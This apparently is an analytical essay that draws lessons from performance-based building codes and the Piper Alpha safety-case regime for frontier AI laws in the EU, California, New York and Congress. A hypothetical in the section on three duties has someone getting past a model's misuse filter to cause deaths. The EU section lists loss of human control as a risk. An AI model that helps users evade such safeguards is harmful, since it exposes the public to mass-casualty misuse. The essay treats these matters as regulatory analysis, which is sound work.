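# Lessons from Performance-Based Building Codes for Outcome-Based Frontier AI Regulation

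## How performance-based building codes work

A performance-based building code states how a finished building must perform and leaves the choice of design and materials to its builders. The older, prescriptive type of code specifies the materials, dimensions and methods. New Zealand, Australia and England all regulate building largely by performance. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) traces the idea to the Code of Hammurabi, which required a house builder to "make the walls solid" by whatever means he liked.

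Governments that want to regulate frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, face a similar choice. They can specify what a developer must do or require the developer to show that its model is safe enough. Building regulators have decades of experience with the second approach, including two failures that official inquiries examined at length.

In New Zealand, thousands of homes built under the new code in the 1990s let in rainwater through or around their cladding, and many of their timber frames rotted. The leaky homes crisis put building firms into receivership and led Parliament to replace the Building Act in 2004. On 14 June 2017, a fire climbed the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) attributed the rapid spread mainly to panels added to the walls in a recent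 refurbishment. The panels had aluminium sheets around a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily.

### Three types of rule for one wall

Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, classify rules by whether the state intervenes when a firm plans, when it acts, or when its output reaches the public. The outside wall of a tall block of flats in England, for example, now falls under rules of all three types.

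A prescriptive rule applies when the firm acts, and specifies what it must do or use. One example is Regulation 7(2) of England's Building Regulations, which covers residential buildings with a storey at least 18 metres above the ground. According to the *Explanatory Note* to the 2018 amendment that introduced it, all materials that become part of the outside wall, apart from some exempt items, must be of European fire class A1 or A2-s1, d0. Materials in these classes burn very little or not at all. A builder complies by using materials with the right classification, and an inspector can check the classification without judging how a fire would behave.

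A performance-based rule states the required result and lets the firm choose the means. In writing on AI, this is usually called an outcome-based rule. For example, Requirement B4(1) of the same regulations requires only that the same wall "adequately resist the spread of fire", without mentioning any material.

A management-based rule requires a firm to have and follow its own plan for finding and controlling risks. Under the *Building Safety Act 2022*, whoever is responsible for part of an occupied higher-risk building must regularly assess its safety risks, including, for a tower, the risk of fire spreading up the outside wall. That person must also take all reasonable steps to prevent these dangers and have arrangements for monitoring and reviewing those steps. A fire would not by itself prove that the person had breached these duties, but failure to carry out the assessment would.

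The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a British safety regulator, notes in its consultation draft *External walls, balconies, and ban on combustible materials* (2026) that regulation 7 applies in addition to B4. A builder who has used only permitted materials must still consider whether the wall as a whole resists fire.

The line between prescriptive and performance standards is also not always sharp. A railway rule can require that trackside plants do not "become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", or that they stay three feet from the track. Coglianese and colleagues count both as performance standards, the first loosely specified and the second tightly. A performance standard for a single pump may give a firm hardly more freedom than a prescriptive rule would.

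Regulators can measure some kinds of performance, but others have to be predicted. A meter in a smokestack measures a factory's emissions hour by hour, whereas a regulator assessing how a tower would fare in a fire has to judge a forecast. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, prefer management-based rules for AI partly because general-purpose models have too many uses for a uniform performance test.

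### Why governments changed their codes

For much of the twentieth century, New Zealand's cities regulated building through prescriptive bylaws modelled on a national standard. Complaints grew that these controls were raising building costs with little benefit to the industry or the public. A decade of official reviews then found that 19 government departments administered building provisions in more than 30 Acts, while local authorities added bylaws that differed from place to place (Su, 2021, *Review of Performance-Based Fire Safety Regulations in Selected Countries*). One of those reviews, from 1986, called the system "multi-leveled, disparate and inefficient" and complained that builders had "little scope" to use cheaper alternatives (quoted in May, 2004, *Performance-Based Regulation and Regulatory Regimes*).

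Prescriptive codes make alternatives hard to use because a list of permitted materials can contain only what its drafters knew about. The maker of a new wall panel has to get the list changed before anyone can use the product. Under a performance-based code, the maker instead has to show that the panel works. New Zealand's Parliament adopted this approach in the Building Act 1991, and the code that followed in 1992 took full effect in 1993. England's first official fire safety guidance under this style of regulation, Approved Document B, dates from 1985. In the United States, a 1993 presidential order directed federal agencies to specify performance objectives wherever feasible.

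The evidence for all this seems to have been rather thin. May regarded greater flexibility and the potential for lower compliance costs as fairly predictable, but treated most other expected effects as hypotheses that depended on how a government designed and ran the system. Coglianese and colleagues found that researchers had hardly begun to study performance standards in practice. They also noted that some firms, especially small ones, would rather be told what to do than pay to work it out.

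Su later judged New Zealand's reform favourably, finding that approvals had become more consistent, that some good innovations had followed, and that the benefits outweighed the problems. But when the reform replaced prescriptive rules with performance-based ones, it also replaced a patchwork of local bylaws with one national code. The gain in consistency may have come more from having a single code than from the form of its rules.

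### The layers of a code

New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) administers the country's building code. According to MBIE's *How the Building Code works*, each technical clause has three levels: objectives, functional requirements and performance criteria. Clause E2, which covers moisture from outside, is one example.

The objective is the social purpose, which for E2 is to safeguard people from illness or injury that could result from moisture entering the building. Below it, the functional requirement is the binding statement of what a part of the building must do. An archived edition of the clause, the Department of Building and Housing's *New Zealand Building Code Clause E2 External Moisture*, requires "adequate resistance to penetration by, and the accumulation of, moisture from the outside". The performance criteria make this more specific, for instance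 by requiring that roofs shed water and that the design make due allowance for the consequences of failure and for uncertainties in construction. A building that meets the criteria also meets the functional requirement and the objective. England's regulations have no third level of performance criteria, and the functional requirement is itself the legal standard.

Performance criteria can be numerical or qualitative. New Zealand's fire clauses, as rewritten in 2012, contained 20 criteria, and Su counts ten of each kind. When a clause uses the phrase "low probability", designers and officials have to argue over whether it means one chance in a hundred or one in a million. Numerical criteria also have problems. For example, the limits on how much smoke and heat people may be exposed to while escaping are the same for everyone, including more vulnerable occupants.

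The simplest way to show compliance with the code is to follow an acceptable solution, an officially published way of building that a council must accept as meeting the code. For keeping rain out of timber-framed walls, this is MBIE's *E2 External Moisture Acceptable Solution E2/AS1* (2025), which runs to nearly 200 pages and reads much like an old prescriptive code. It covers buildings up to three storeys and ten metres high, with vertical walls. It even restricts the colour of the finish. A flush-finished fibre cement wall must have a colour with a reflectivity of at least 40%, because dark walls get hotter, expand more and are more likely to crack at the joints. Any component or junction that the document does not show is outside its scope.

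An official verification method is a published calculation or test, and a design that passes it must also be accepted. For example, the method for external moisture, indexed in Building CodeHub's *Verification Method E2/VM1*, cites a standard for testing building façades. Any other design is an alternative solution, and the applicant must show that it meets the code.

In New Zealand, a building that follows an acceptable solution is treated as complying with the code. England's approved documents are similar, but following one is only evidence of compliance, which a builder can cite in court. The building must still meet the functional requirement, and the Grenfell Tower Inquiry stresses that following the guidance does not ensure that it does.

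### What "adequately" leaves open

B4(1) requires external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire" over the walls and to other buildings, with the standard depending on the building's height, use and position. It does not specify how far or how fast a fire may spread before a wall fails to comply, how certain the designer must be that the wall will perform adequately, or which test to use.

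New Zealand's code uses the same word but defines it. In the Parliamentary Counsel Office's *Building Regulations 1992* (1992), adequate means "adequate to achieve the objectives of the building code". Under the relevant objective, a wall's resistance to rain is adequate if damp does not make people ill or injure them. This rules out judging the wall by its cost or by common practice, but it gives the designer nothing to measure.

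The Grenfell Tower Inquiry assumed that the drafters of B4(1) chose the word "adequately" to accommodate every sort of building, and on its reading, what counts as adequate depends heavily on circumstances. Even on a tower built wholly of concrete, flames can leave one window and enter the flat above. English practice tolerates this under a "stay put" policy, in which residents of other flats remain indoors, because only a few people have to move. Once a continuous layer of combustible material covers the outside, fire can reach many flats and that reasoning no longer holds. Whether the wall is adequate then depends on how quickly firefighters can reach the fire, who lives in the building, how they would learn of a fire and how they would get out.

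Nobody can decide whether a wall is adequate by looking at the wall alone. The requirement's flexibility is useful because a wall that is safe on a two-storey office may be deadly on a tower, but it also means that someone competent has to assess each building. In its 2026 draft, HSE proposed keeping the wording of B4(1) and adding guidance on what, in the government's view, would satisfy it.

### Evidence and safety cases

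In New Zealand, an applicant with an alternative solution has to satisfy the building consent authority, usually the local council, "on reasonable grounds" that the design complies with the Building Code. MBIE's official guidance, *Alternative solutions for compliance with the Building Code*, lists evidence that may help. The applicant can submit calculations, test results, computer models, or a study of site conditions, such as how sheltered the site is. The applicant can also compare the design with an acceptable solution and justify each departure from it. Evidence from earlier experience includes a council's approval of the same product on a comparable building, an MBIE ruling in a similar dispute, or the product's record in use. The remaining evidence comes from third parties: the manufacturer's technical literature, an appraisal certificate, or the opinion of an expert or peer reviewer.

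The kinds of evidence differ greatly in strength. A data sheet comes from the manufacturer, which wants to sell the panel, and an earlier approval is only as reliable as the check behind it. MBIE does not rank these kinds of evidence in its guidance. It advises the applicant to present "a strongly argued case" with as many of them as possible, and does not ask for evidence that counts against the design. The council may bring in outside help to assess the evidence.

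A safety case is a more disciplined version of the same exercise. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it shows which evidence supports each step of the argument. The "safety case report" in the *Building Safety Act 2022* is less demanding. The Act requires it to contain the risk assessments and a brief description of the steps taken, though ministers may prescribe more.

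A hypothetical example is a ten-storey block of flats with a stay put policy. The claim is that its outside wall resists fire well enough for residents to stay indoors while firefighters deal with a fire in another flat. The argument for this claim has three steps, and each needs its own evidence.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | A doubt that would break the step |
|---|---|---|
| Fire does not climb past the flat above before firefighters control it | Full-scale fire test of a complete wall; fire service arrival times | The test was shorter than the time firefighters need |
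| The wall on the building matches the wall in the test | Delivery records; photographs from site inspections | The contractor switched to a different insulation |
| The wall stays in that condition | Maintenance plan; regular inspections | Later work left gaps in the fire barriers inside the wall |

A doubt like those in the last column is called a defeater if it is specific and would, if true, break a step in the case. For example, even an excellent fire test can't rule out that the contractor switched the insulation, and a reviewer who reads only the test report would miss that possibility.

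### Regulatory capture

All of this relies on the judgment of the person who reads the argument, who may work for the government or for a certifier, a public or private body that attests that a product or building meets the rules. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's or certifier's judgment bends towards the interests of those it checks, with or without corruption. May explains that under New Zealand's 1991 Act, owners could take their plans to the council or to a private certifier, whose certificate the council had to accept. Even an honest certifier in that position can have a commercial reason not to become known as strict.

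The form of the rule affects how easily anyone would notice an inspector favouring a builder. Under regulation 7(2), the inspector has to overlook a board of the wrong class, which stays on the wall where others can find it. Under B4(1), the inspector only has to resolve a doubtful question in the builder's favour, and on paper that may look the same as sound professional judgment.

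## What frontier AI rules ask developers to show

England's Requirement B4(1) obliges a builder to put up a wall that adequately resists fire, and someone then has to argue that a particular wall meets that standard. The main European and American laws on frontier AI contain few duties of that kind. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety plan and follow it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. The European Union (EU) goes further with a voluntary code, signed by most of the large Western developers, under which a developer explains to the regulator in writing why its model's risks are acceptable. The developer does not need the regulator's agreement before release. Three proposals in the US Congress, none of which is law, would give the government more say.

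Frontier AI rules have a common element, the safety framework, which is a developer's written plan for finding and controlling catastrophic risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes signs of an emerging consensus on such plans.

### Three duties and one filter

Suppose a developer's published plan says that if tests show a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, the developer will release it only with a filter that blocks at least 95% of dangerous requests in testing. The developer's next model has this ability, so the developer installs a filter that blocks 96% and releases the model. Six months later, someone gets past the filter and kills people with the model's help.

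If the law requires only that developers follow their own published plans, this developer has complied, because it promised 95% and achieved 96%. No official had to decide whether 95% was enough.

Under a duty to justify, the developer would have had to explain to a reader why it thought the filter was good enough. It might argue that making a weapon takes dozens of answers, so it would catch and ban a user long before the user had them all. The reader might reply that a user could spread the questions over many accounts. How much this exchange protects anyone depends on whether the reader has the power to reject the developer's argument.

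A duty to be safe applies to the model itself, regardless of the developer's paperwork. Under the strictest form of this duty, the deaths alone would put the developer in breach. Legislators usually want something milder. In September 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft in which Senate negotiators combined a "duty of care" for AI firms with a government power to block unsafe models. A duty of care normally requires reasonable precautions. A court would ask whether a careful developer would have released the model with that filter. The developer could cite its plan, but the plan alone would not decide the case.

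Suppose the filter blocked only 90% and nobody was hurt. The developer has broken its plan, and an auditor can prove it by comparing the 90% with the 95% in the plan. People could still disagree about whether the model was unsafe. A duty to follow a plan is therefore by far the easiest to enforce, but the developer chose the 95% target and can usually change it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, the developer must test the model with state-of-the-art methods, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model adequately secure. Like B4(1), the article gives no figure for how much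 risk may remain.

The Safety and Security chapter of a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives the details. A developer that signs the code must consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer sets its own acceptance criteria for each risk. These are normally measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer has to explain why staying within these criteria keeps the risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards work less well than they appear to. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable.

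The developer then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain in detail why the remaining risks are acceptable and describe how the developer decided to proceed. It must also set out the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, which is close to listing the defeaters of a safety case.

The Act and the Code relate to each other much as England's functional requirements and approved documents do. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act, but by the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Signing still has practical benefits, because the AI Office focuses on whether a signatory is following the Code, and the Commission can take the firm's commitments into account when it sets a fine. A developer that does not sign must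 show by other adequate means that it complies, like a builder with an alternative solution. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

The comparison doesn't extend to content. An acceptable solution for a timber wall specifies which materials go where, whereas the Code sets out how a developer should organise its reasoning. A developer that follows the Code in full still chooses its own risk tiers and safety margins.

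The EU also has no equivalent of a building consent. The developer must normally submit its report by the time it puts the model on the market, though in some cases it may file an interim report and send the full one up to 15 business days later. A weak justification therefore does not stop a release by itself. The Commission has to act, by demanding information, running its own evaluation, ordering further safeguards, or having the model restricted or recalled. Developers have had to meet the Article 55 duties since 2 August 2025, with two more years for models already on the market by then. The Commission can enforce these duties, including through fines, from 2 August 2026.

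Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but they require intent or negligence. A developer that misled the AI Office therefore risks a fine. If a developer argued carefully and its justification still proves wrong, it may have to take its model off the market but should not be fined.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds at which they consider a capability potentially catastrophic, the safeguards they apply, their use of outside assessors and how they protect the model against theft. The statute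 does not set the thresholds or require the safeguards to be adequate.

When a developer releases a new model, it also publishes summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. It regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Neither step involves approval, and SB 53 gives the office no power to refuse a model even if the developer reports accepting a large risk.

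SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. According to the AI news site TensorFeed, the state attorney general enforces the law. A developer can therefore face a penalty for dishonest statements even if its model harms nobody, but not for a poor argument made honestly.

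A developer can also change its plan. If the change is material, the developer must publish the new plan and a justification within 30 days, but it does not have to persuade anyone. The company in the filter example could lower its target from 95% to 80%, publish its reasons and comply with the new target.

California was still working out how to apply the law late in 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argued that the state's choices would affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

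New York came close to imposing a duty on large developers to be safe. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 barred them from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) grouped the act with bills in California and Michigan that would make developers publish safety and security protocols. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and replaced most of the text with provisions modelled on SB 53.

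New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

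### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main federal proposals on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime for advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who decides what is safe enough and who does the testing.

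The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* records its referral to committee on 23 July 2026. Unusually, the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines how much safety is enough. Under this text, risk mitigation is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each.

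One natural reading of the bill, which gives no formula, is that it compares expected benefits with expected losses. Suppose a developer expects benefits worth $200 billion, and the catastrophe would cost $2 trillion. The model passes if the chance of catastrophe is below 10%, the point at which the expected loss equals the benefits. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is $20 billion, and at 20% it is $400 billion. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the chance, so the result depends on whose estimate the reader believes.

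The permitted risk also rises with the forecast benefit. If the same developer forecast benefits of $1 trillion, it could accept a 50% chance of the same disaster. B4(1), by contrast, does not allow fire to spread faster over a wall when the flats behind it are more valuable. Anyone applying the FRONTIER test would have to examine the developer's forecasts of gains in medicine or productivity as closely as its safety tests.

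The definition of catastrophic risk narrows what the developer has to address. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as help with a weapon or a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a model helped 10,000 fraudsters steal $200,000 each in separate frauds, the definition would not cover the $2 billion total loss. An earlier federal draft, from June, omitted the single-incident wording, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the privacy think tank FPF. The state laws include that wording.

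The July text would require a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years to publish a framework, comply with it and hire an independent auditor every year to check that compliance. For a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed "independent verification organization" would also assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate to reach the acceptable level.

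To get a licence, such a verifier would submit its proposed benchmarks and methods to an Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified fell short, but it would have a defence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. According to PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, verifiers would have broad immunity from lawsuits, and their reports to the government would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

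The bill's computing threshold is 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, and the July text lets the Under Secretary raise it but not lower it. As training methods improve, a developer may be able to build an equally dangerous model with computing below the threshold, and so would not need a framework for it.

Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has since proposed a revised version, so far without formal backing from Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the July bill. The July version would have displaced state laws on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but the revised one would leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three proposals, with no binding federal safety standards.

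Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce licensing, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If a developer's argument failed, the model would stay off the market without anyone having to prove harm. Like FRONTIER, the act would rely on independent verification organisations for testing.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would give the government a larger role. Officials would write binding safety standards, and evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal or external deployment. The Secretary of Commerce could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body, could also require companies to set and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against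 third parties, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, adds civil penalties for violations. Celeste Maloy, the one Republican sponsor, said there that companies "ought to be able to show they've done their homework". But the developer's own account would count for less, because the government would have its own test results. Most of the measures would start 18 months after enactment, although the emergency power to halt models would apply almost immediately.

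Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups signed a letter asking the Senate to let government, not AI companies, set mandatory standards. The SAFE draft matches this request most closely, while the revised FRONTIER Act does not meet it.

### Federal reviews without a published standard

The Trump administration has been reviewing models without a licensing law. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, it said it did not intend to create mandatory licensing. On 12 June, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that these controls and other steps amount to licensing in practice.

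Four members of Congress from both parties asked the department for its technical evaluations and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Sam Liccardo's office. In August, five Democratic senators were still objecting to opaque standards for judging national security risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Mark Warner's office. "Adequately" is vague, but a builder at least knows that the wall has to resist fire, whereas a developer that does not know the criteria can hardly write an argument to meet them. The administration has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

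### How the rules compare

The table treats the AI Act and its Code together because most large developers comply through the Code. It uses the July text of FRONTIER.

| Rule and status | Who sets the acceptable risk | What the developer must show | Who reads it | Can the reader reject it? | What follows if it is false or wrong | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code; enforceable since August 2026 | The developer, subject to Commission review | Why the model's systemic risks are acceptable | AI Office | Yes, but there is no approval step before release | Orders to fix, restrict or recall; fines for intent or negligence | Management-based, with a duty to justify |
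| California SB 53; in force | The developer | What its plan is and that it follows it | The public; Office of Emergency Services | No | Up to $1 million per violation; good-faith errors exempt | Disclosure and management-based |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended; in force from January 2027 | The developer | Much the same as in California | The public; a new state office | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Disclosure and management-based |
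| FRONTIER Act; bill | The bill, as benefits outweighing risk | That it follows its plan; for the largest firms, that safeguards are adequate | Auditors, licensed verifiers and the Commerce Department | Verifiers can call for corrective action | Emergency orders if catastrophe is imminent | Management-based, with a performance test for the largest firms |
| MONITOR Act; bill | The federal regulator | That the model qualifies for approval | Verifiers and the regulator | Yes, before release | The government can block a dangerous model | Licensing |
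| SAFE AI Act; discussion draft | The government | That the model meets federal standards | Government evaluators | Yes, before deployment | Civil penalties; liability to third parties | Depends on the standards |

The state laws fall under two types because they impose two duties. The duty to publish a framework is disclosure-based, since it gives outsiders information and leaves them to act on it. The duty to comply with that framework is management-based. Neither duty is performance-based, because a developer could meet both while releasing a model that most experts would call dangerous, as long as its framework allowed the release and the developer described the risk truthfully.

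The EU's rules are harder to classify because Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks, which sounds like an outcome requirement, but most of the Code covers how a company reaches its decision. The Model Report is the performance-based element, since the developer has to defend the outcome there. Lessons from performance-based building codes therefore apply most directly to that report and to FRONTIER's test for the largest firms. They apply only partly to SB 53, because a California developer does not have to convince an official that its model is safe enough.

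Licensing, as in MONITOR, determines when the regulator makes a decision but not which criteria it uses. A licence could depend on a measured result, a sound management plan or a list of required safeguards. The standards in the SAFE draft could also take different forms. A federal standard that required filters to block 99% of dangerous requests in a set test would be performance-based, while one that specified which filter to install would be prescriptive.

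## The case for letting developers argue that a model is safe

A federal rule that filters must block 99% of dangerous requests would need someone in government to know that 99% is enough, that the prescribed test resembles what attackers do, and that a filter will still be the right safeguard for next year's models. People who favour safety cases doubt that any official knows these things. They would have the developer work out what makes its model safe enough, write the argument down and defend it.

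*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation the Centre for the Governance of AI, is an early statement of this view. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had by then shown interest in the idea. Under the proposal, reviewers presume that a system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. The developer must show that it followed its own safety framework and explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable. The company that promised a 95% filter and installed a 96% one would therefore have to explain why a 95% filter is good enough.

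### Why not a list of safeguards?

Developers learn about a new model before anyone else, and some of their know-how is hard to pass on even when the law requires them to share information. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to narrow this gap, but the companies still have most of the expertise. Buhl and colleagues therefore think it is more efficient to make developers, rather than officials, identify adequate safety practices.

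Rules also become outdated. If a legislature made today's best safety test compulsory, developers would have to keep running it even after finding a better one, and would get no credit for doing more than the rule required. A safety case lets the developer choose the method, so the same legal duty can cover both a model too weak to do serious harm and a later one that is dangerous without its safeguards.

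Another weakness of checklists is that a plant can pass every item on a list drawn from past accidents and still explode for a reason that isn't on it. *The Development of Safety Legislation* (Cullen, 1996) illustrates this with two British accidents. In 1862 a beam broke at Hartley Colliery and blocked the mine's only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later, a new law required every seam to have at least two outlets. In 1974 a badly designed modification failed at a chemical plant at Flixborough, and the explosion killed 28 workers. No single physical fix would have prevented the next such accident, because major accidents often come from several faults coinciding, and the same combination rarely recurs. The regulations that eventually followed required firms to find their own hazards and show that they had controlled them.

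Lists of required checks work for some hazards. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson 2002), an Australian offshore safety official's review of mainly British experience, describes 1965 rules that required a trained person to inspect every safety device on a power press after each resetting. Those rules, backed by active inspectors, were widely credited with a dramatic fall in accidents. But a power press injures people in a few well-known ways, while the harms a frontier model could cause are not so limited or well understood.

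Judith Hackitt, a former chair of HSE who reviewed England's building regulations after Grenfell, has argued that more prescriptive rules are less likely to produce a culture in which people want to behave well. Envirotec's *Opportunity knocks* (2025) reports that she cited the Volkswagen emissions scandal as an example of firms gaming a regulatory regime. The example is awkward for opponents of prescription because Volkswagen evaded a limit on exhaust emissions, which is a performance standard.

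### The burden of proof

Supporters expect developers to learn from writing a safety case. Wilkinson describes an oil company that, while preparing one for a 1970s platform, found long stretches of pressure relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves. A failure there would have had major consequences, and the company spent about £6 million on modifications. For some operators, he writes, the safety case was the first systematic analysis of how their installation worked.

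A written argument also lets outsiders challenge specific claims. Suppose a developer claims that its model is safe because users cannot get past the filter, and a researcher then publishes a way past it. Anyone with the safety case can see which claim has failed and what else depended on it. A regulator could also use the safety case after an accident to judge whether the developer had been negligent.

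Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases to specific rules for frontier AI, though not in every field, because the technology is new and poorly understood, the stakes may be high, and the few companies involved have the resources for the work. They suggest that as methods mature, regulators could turn the best ones into specific rules for later models of similar capability. They also accept that reviewers will sometimes pass inadequate cases, as happened with the Nimrod military aircraft. Its safety case described it as safe "when manifestly it was not", according to Haddon-Cave (2017) in *Zen and safety cases*.

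### Regulatory markets

Someone still has to review a safety case. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes creating an industry of private regulators supervised by the government. Hadfield was then affiliated with OpenAI, and Clark was at Anthropic.

For self-driving cars, the government would set the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate. Private regulators would apply for licences by showing that their methods could achieve it, and every car company would have to hire one. A private regulator might collect driving data from its clients' cars, use machine learning to spot dangerous behaviour, and require changes. Clients could switch to a cheaper or more efficient regulator, but not to a laxer one, because every regulator would have to meet the same outcome to keep its licence. The government would track accidents among each regulator's clients and could suspend or revoke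 the licence of any regulator that fell short.

The scheme is meant to address two problems: governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and the industry bodies that write technical standards have no democratic mandate to decide how much risk the public should bear. Hadfield and Clark criticised the EU's AI Act, then a proposal, for requiring companies to manage risk without saying what risk was acceptable. They also hoped competition would attract investment in new tools for overseeing AI, which they did not expect civil servants to invent.

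A market of competing regulators suits cars better than frontier models. Car crashes are frequent enough for a government to compare crash rates among different regulators' clients, but it can't wait for a series of AI-assisted biological attacks to find out which regulator is doing badly. It would have to assess the regulators' methods instead, as the FRONTIER Act would do when licensing verifiers. Hadfield and Clark concede that such a market is also hard to sustain if only two or three companies develop a given type of AI. Buhl and colleagues see the small number of frontier developers as a reason to use safety cases, since a regulator can read each one closely.

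Hadfield and Clark also warn that private regulators might help their clients cheat, and that governments might neglect to supervise the regulators.

### Piper Alpha

Supporters most often cite a precedent from the North Sea. On 6 July 1988, night-shift workers on the Piper Alpha oil platform tried to restart a pump that was out of service for maintenance. They did not know that someone had removed a safety valve from its relief line. Condensate, a light and highly flammable liquid, leaked out and exploded, and the resulting fires killed 167 men. The platform had a permit system to stop one job from endangering another, but it had broken down.

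Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. Vielvoye (1990) reported in Oil & Gas Journal that Cullen found many offshore safety regulations unduly restrictive because they imposed solutions rather than objectives. They had also fallen behind the technology, and the official guidance discouraged alternatives. Cullen saw a danger that companies would put compliance ahead of wider safety considerations.

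Cullen's other findings make it harder to blame Piper Alpha on prescriptive rules alone. Government inspectors visited in June 1987 and June 1988, and both times they missed deficiencies that Cullen thought easy to find. The inspectorate was persistently short of staff. Scale in the fire-water pipes, a long-standing problem, had blocked many of the outlets, and the operator, Occidental, had not finished replacing the pipes. Competent inspectors might have caught some of this under the old rules, although Cullen doubted that inspections of that kind could ever show whether a company was managing safety well.

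The government's 1992 regulations required the operator of each installation to send HSE a safety case showing that its management system was adequate, that it had identified the major hazards, and that it had reduced the risks as far as was "reasonably practicable". In British law, this means taking a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. An operator could not justify leaving out a valve by citing the value of the oil, whereas FRONTIER would let a developer cite the benefits of its model. Barrell (1992), then head of HSE's offshore division, explained in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* that the burden of proof lay with the operator.

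After 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully run an installation without a safety case that HSE had accepted. An operator that failed to follow its own procedures could be prosecuted. Cullen called this "self-regulation fenced with criminal sanctions". California's SB 53 also requires a developer to follow its own plan, but no official has to accept the plan first.

Some prescriptive rules remained. After the disaster, the government ordered operators to fit emergency shutdown valves or move existing ones, and Cullen recommended putting goals first and using detailed rules only where a single solution would work.

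### Did the North Sea become safer?

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports a potential cut of about 70% in the risk of death, based on 13 safety cases that contained enough numerical data. The operators' estimates implied four deaths a year across the 13 installations before the planned improvements and 1.19 afterwards. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

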